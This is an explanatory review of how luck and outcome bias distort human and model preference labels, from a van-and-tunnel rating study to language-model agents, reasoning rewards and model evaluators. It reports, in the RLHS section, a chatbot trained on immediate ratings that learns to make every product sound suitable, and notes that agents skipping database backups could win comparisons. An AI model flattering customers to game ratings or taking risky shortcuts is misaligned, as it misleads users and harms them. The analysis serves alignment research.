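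There are two reasons to doubt this. One comes from a check that they apply to their other experiments. They argue that if an intervention only helped people understand the rewards better, labels from the group that received it should have the lowest loss under every model. That happened here, with the "start with" group having the lowest loss under both regret and the change in expected return. The control group had the highest loss under the change in expected return. The simplest reading is that the ten people in the "start with" group labelled more consistently, perhaps because they understood the game better.

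The other reason concerns the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements and typically discards every pair on which two groups have equal losses. The printed statistics imply that it kept about 120 pairs when it compared these two groups under the change in expected return, but more than 230 under regret, although both comparisons used the same two sets of labels. The likely cause is that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the best scale factor, which sets how noisy the modelled rater is, separately for each group. When two groups get different factors, their losses differ even on pairs where they gave the same answer. The significant result may therefore reflect different noise levels as much as different answers.

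Learning from the labels also gave mixed results. A learner that assumed people judge clips by the change in expected return reached a near-optimal policy more often with the "start with" labels than with the control labels. A learner that assumed people judge by regret benefited from the "decision-making" labels only when it had many of them, and did no better or did worse with few. All groups were small, and the runs behind each learning curve used different random subsets of the same labels, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

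The attention check may also have removed some of the people the experiment was meant to find. It excludes anyone who prefers a clip that ends at a sheep to one that doesn't. In the paper's illustration, one of the tunnel exits has a sheep on it. A rater who judges decisions would prefer a van that made a good gamble and came out at the sheep to a van that made a mistake but avoided the sheep. If the map used for the labels also had a sheep at an exit, the check would have excluded this rater as inattentive.

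### What raters respond to

The labels support different conclusions for games with and without chance. In games without chance, people who know the rules look ahead, and regret describes their labels better than summed reward does. They readily judge by another rule if someone shows them the score or teaches them to calculate it, but changing only the question affects their judgments much less.

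These experiments don't yet show whether raters judge decisions or outcomes when chance is involved. The control group's accuracies could come from raters who mostly reward luck on the few pairs that show it, raters who mostly ignore luck, or a mixture of the two. The off-road robot study by Nayak and colleagues also has human labels from a partly random environment, but its comparisons don't separate the driver's choices from the noise.

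The laboratory experiments are therefore still the best evidence on how luck affects raters' judgments, and they suggest that asking raters directly about decision quality won't eliminate this effect. Baron and Hershey told people to judge the quality of the thinking, and outcomes still changed their ratings. The tunnel study is consistent with this, since asking about decision-making did not bring the labels closer to regret. But it is weak confirmation, because few of its clips involved luck and its groups were small.

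A better test would not be hard to run with the same game. Instead of random clips, it would use three kinds of pairs:

- the same tunnel entered from the same square, with a good exit in one clip and a bad exit in the other
- a good decision with a bad exit against a mistake with a good exit
- a good decision with a good exit against a mistake with a bad exit, as a check that raters understand the game

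In the first kind of pair, a rater who judges decisions answers "same", and a rater who judges outcomes picks the lucky clip. The second kind matters most for a learner because the two raters choose opposite clips. To detect a change in the share of lucky choices from 60% to 50%, such a study needs about 390 labels on pairs of the second kind for each question, and more if each person gives several labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have published their labels, so anyone can count how their raters answered the pairs in which a tunnel appears.

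### Instructions for raters

The results suggest it matters that instructions explain how chance affects the score, though wording alone probably won't make this clear to raters. Practice pairs with feedback changed raters' judgments much more than a new question did, but took about twice as long per person.

In a random environment, the practice has to teach the average over possible results. In the tunnel example, the lesson should value entering the tunnel at $35 before the exit is known, and keep that value whichever exit follows. The published lesson instead uses a "biggest possible final score" that changes with the exit. Some practice pairs should also show a good decision that ends badly, with feedback explaining why it is still the better choice.

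This teaching requires raters to know or estimate the odds, and to do a harder calculation than the one that people failed to carry over to the spaceship game. A designer could print the average for each risky action so that raters don't have to calculate it, but a designer who can compute that average already knows much of what the labels are meant to provide. The designer can print the averages in a practice game with known rewards, where raters might learn to ignore the exit. It is unknown whether they would keep doing so in another game, and the spaceship results are not encouraging.

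The alternative is to ask raters to judge outcomes and let the learner account for the odds. Raters find outcomes easier to judge, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is the only reworded question that moved labels significantly towards its intended score. But asking about "immediate" outcomes excludes where the agent ends up, which matters when clips are short. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" includes the end position, and its labels led to better policies than the control labels in the tunnel game, though it didn't significantly change what raters judged. Learning from outcome judgments also requires a reward function that takes the resulting state as an input.

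Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting people's judgements of both the results and the decisions, since a learner could combine them. This works only if the questions about each reliably produce different labels on the same lucky clips, which their tunnel experiment doesn't show. A designer could first test both questions on a few hundred clips with a known luck term. If raters choose the lucky clip equally often under both, the labels contain only one kind of judgement.

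Designers should also check which raters their quality filters remove. A rule that drops anyone who prefers a clip ending in a crash is sensible if every crash is a mistake. In a random environment, it drops raters who correctly recognise bad luck and keeps those who judge by the outcome. The remaining labels look cleaner but reward luck more. A safer filter uses pairs in which one clip has both the better decision and the better outcome, because raters who judge decisions and raters who judge outcomes should agree on those pairs.

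## Lucky answers and lucky runs in language models

In the van game, a clip contains several moves, and a tunnel can turn a good move into a loss. Most comparisons that train language models have only one step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the preference models hardly differ in that case. Luck matters again when a language model holds a long conversation or acts on its own. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning raises a similar problem.

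### One prompt, two replies

When a rater compares two replies to the same prompt, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the whole reply. Suppose the replies are worth 3 and 1 to the rater, and the best possible reply would be worth 4. The rewards differ by 2, and so do the regrets, which are 1 and 3. A model based on either quantity therefore predicts that the rater picks the better reply 88% of the time. A model based on the change in expected return predicts the same, because the state value is the same for both replies and cancels, and no random transition adds a luck term.

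Language models choose their words partly at random, but Knox and colleagues point out that a model writes its reply without interacting with the environment, which here is the person reading it. Chance affects which reply the model writes, but the rater judges the finished text, and a reply that came out well by chance is still a good reply.

This works if the rater can see how good the reply is. Advice about which laptop to buy turns out well or badly only later, so the rater has to predict the result.

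### Conversations and agents

In a conversation with several turns, the user's next message is a random transition. The same sensible question from the assistant may get a helpful answer from one user and an irritated one from another, and a rater comparing the two conversations sees the difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers do not yet widely use such comparisons in training.

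Chance more often affects language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools or using websites. Suppose one tool works 90% of the time and another 60%, and a rater compares one run with each. In 36% of pairs only the better tool works, and in 6% only the worse one does, so when the results differ, they favour the worse tool one time in seven. With enough pairs, the learner still ranks the tools correctly. It can rank options in the wrong order if failures are rare but serious, as with the gamble that raters preferred in 66% of comparisons although it was worth −9.1 on average. An agent that changes a database without making a backup saves time in nearly every run, so the shortcut would win most comparisons.

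As in the simple gambles, the effect of these labels depends on whether the learner's reward can take account of the result. Knox and colleagues note that the usual training of language models assumes the reward depends on the prompt and the reply but not on what follows. A learner with such a reward attributes a bad result to the action. A learner that scores the transcript of a whole run also takes the tool's responses as input, so it can distinguish a lucky run from an unlucky one. Direct preference optimisation on whole runs has the same weakness as contrastive preference learning, in that it makes a shortcut more likely if the shortcut happened to work.

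### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics problem has no random transitions, but a model can still be lucky if it guesses the answer or makes two errors that cancel. Reward for results marks only the final answer, while reward for steps marks each step separately. If a five-step solution has an error in step three that another error in step four cancels, reward for results gives all five steps full credit, but reward for steps marks down the two wrong ones. To mark steps, the rater must know whether each one is sound, much as a rater must to give regret labels.

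Averaging over many questions removes the luck from guessing, but it doesn't always lead to good reasoning. Suppose a hard question has four options and needs five steps of reasoning, and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. Careful reasoning then succeeds in 0.7⁵ = 17% of attempts, and a blind guess in 25%. Rewarding only the final answer favours the guess, even though each method's average reward over many questions matches its success rate. If the model had to write the answer without seeing options, a blind guess would almost never succeed, and the same reward would favour reasoning.

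Researchers have been comparing feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on results for several years. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) summarises the earlier results in mathematics, where feedback on steps trained better checkers of solutions than feedback on results did. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that models needed feedback on steps to get their reasoning right, even when the share of wrong final answers was similar.

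More recent measurements suggest that correct answers often come with bad reasoning, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 written-out solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The rate was highest on the knowledge questions of HotpotQA, at 68% on average, and was 55% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own measure, so a different cut-off would change these percentages.

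The form of the question also affects how often a model is right by luck. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) classified outputs in which the choice, the reasoning or both were wrong. On one set of true/false questions, about 96% of such outputs from Gemma had the right choice with wrong reasoning. Models sometimes guessed before writing any reasoning. In a few cases, a slightly wrong calculation still gave a result closest to the right option. In about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs on multiple-choice questions, the choice was correct because the right option was "something else", which a wrong calculation can also lead to.

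*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that the leading models of early 2025 often reached the right answer through faulty solutions even on olympiad problems, and concluded that marking only final answers greatly overestimates their reasoning ability. Newer models have since overtaken these models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models now.

There is less evidence on how training on flawed reasoning affects a model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions, and replaced a growing share of the good ones with solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy fell steadily once more than a quarter of the examples were flawed, but by at most 0.09 even when all of them were. This suggests that a modest share of bad reasoning does limited damage. But every flawed solution ended in a wrong answer, and the model learned by imitation,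 not from rewards, so the result doesn't measure the effect of rewarding wrong reasoning that ends in a right answer.

The same gap between result and process appears in longer tasks. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audits the decisions that clinical AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis, including when the final diagnosis is acceptable. It holds that reviewers must judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. A separate check uses the later evidence to look for invented facts and for decisions that relied on results not yet available, but it doesn't score clinical quality. This separation would also suit raters of agent runs, because the person judging a decision wouldn't need to see how the run ended.

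*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that scoring decisions by their results in tests of language models is defensible only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true odds.

### Showing raters what happened next

Hiding the result protects raters from outcome bias, but it makes them rely on their own forecasts, which a chatbot can influence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shop assistant that learns from customers' ratings. If customers rate the conversation before they use the product, the assistant gets higher ratings by making every product sound suitable.

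Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy.
2. A language model acting as a model of the world simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such interactions with their results in view.
4. The chatbot trains on these comparisons in the usual way.

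The simulated result may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, the method replaces the rater's forecast with one the agent can't inflate.

The main tests used ten product categories. Each case had three products, each with a price and eight features, and only the chatbot could see the full list. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. When it trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the score rose.

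In a study with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 0.64 | 0.23 |

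(The last row comes from asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item, and has nothing to do with regret as a sum of advantages.)

This is good evidence that hindsight helps when bad results come from bad advice. Bad results in the shop nearly always came from bad advice, because a television either has the required resolution or lacks it. Chance could affect the result when the product list doesn't specify a feature, since the buyer is then gambling.

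Luck matters more if the same advice can turn out well or badly. Suppose a chatbot can recommend a refurbished laptop or a new one. The refurbished laptop is worth 1 more than the new one if it lasts, which happens 90% of the time, and 20 less if it breaks. On average it is worth 1.1 less (0.9 − 2 = −1.1), so the chatbot should recommend the new one. This is the earlier gamble with a smaller loss. As before, an evaluator who sees one simulated result and makes logistic errors prefers the refurbished laptop 66% of the time, so the chatbot learns to recommend it.

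Liang and colleagues define the value of advice in hindsight as an average over the world model's possible results, and training samples results from that model. Sampling would preserve the average if the evaluator rated each result in proportion to its worth, but comparisons carry little information about how bad a rare failure was.

Simulation also offers an easy remedy, because the world model can produce many results for the same advice. If the evaluator sees ten results for the refurbished laptop and compares their average with the new one, the refurbished laptop comes out ahead only 36% of the time and the chatbot learns the right advice. As with batches of robot runs, the averaging must happen before the comparison. The world model must also get the odds roughly right, a stricter requirement than producing one plausible result. Liang and colleagues did not test advice with random results,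 so this is a prediction from the arithmetic.

### Language models as raters

The evaluator in that training was itself a language model, as in much recent work, so it matters whether such evaluators also favour luck. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias, "fallacy oversight", in which a model evaluator ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured twelve biases in six model evaluators and found that the more advanced models were not always more resistant to these biases.

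Mohammadi tested whether model raters notice faults in how an agent handled a case. A scripted customer-service agent handles refund requests correctly, and the experimenter then inserts one fault into a copy of the run. One kind of fault is paying a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. If the customer is in fact owed the full price, the payment is correct, but only by luck. The set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In 175 of the faulty runs the case still ends as it should, and in 200 the final reply to the customer is unchanged.

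A model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the correct runs.

The wording of the task also mattered. When the model saw every step and had to check each one, its flag rate was 100 percentage points higher on runs with hidden faults than on the matching correct runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference was 69 points. The van raters, however, didn't move towards regret when asked about decision-making. The model result comes from one model and artificial faults, and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged every correct run as faulty. *The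 Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar way to test a model rater, in which one model writes a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation and the rater has to say whether both are correct.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) instead holds the decision fixed and assigns the result by chance. The experiment is about agents that write lessons from their past runs and read them before the next one. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent can use either of two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool shows that one succeeds 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. A scripted run uses one tool and either succeeds or fails with a temporary error, and a language model writes a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then sees the log, the run's result and the lesson, and names the tool it would use next.

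Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if they had read a lesson written from that failure, compared with 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%). Football clubs showed the same asymmetry, dismissing unlucky coaches but not sparing lucky ones.

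Individual models differed widely from the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had run, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects. For the six models with clear effects, the table gives the share of answers that named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. With an irrelevant note, that share was 4.3% for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for the other five. Under "Told to judge the decision", the instructions for writing the lesson also tell the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. In the last column, the writer gets the same instructions after a success as after a failure and may say that nothing needs to change.

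| Model | Standard lesson | Told to judge the decision | Same instructions for both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Telling the writer to judge the decision solved the problem for Gemini but did nothing for Mistral. Stating the odds more fully may also help. The lesson's effect was 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log described failures as independent one-off events, and 18 points in the other half. Some of the larger effect may be reasonable, since a recent failure could mean that a tool is currently broken. The 4-point effect is an error, because that explanation doesn't apply when failures are independent.

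This test examines how luck affects the lessons a model draws and its next choice, but no model in it rated or compared runs. Nakayashiki cites a study by Almeida and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to rating but concerns hindsight. In that study, language models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

Models built to imitate people may pick up outcome bias from their data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collects answers from over 2,000 people for building "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person would. It includes Baron and Hershey's bypass case. People rated the decision 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death, and the gap was similar when they were asked again in a later wave. The version with the death appears to have stated a lower risk, 2% instead of 8%, which would make the decision better in that version. An accurate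 twin of these people would also rate the decision higher after a success.

No published study appears to have isolated luck in comparisons of agent runs, whether the raters were people or models. Nakayashiki's materials would make such a study fairly easy, because each task already has four scripted runs, in which a good or bad choice of tool leads to either success or failure. A rater would see the log and two of the runs. The most informative pair would be the better tool's failure and the worse tool's success, because a rater who judges decisions would choose the failure, while one who judges results would choose the success.
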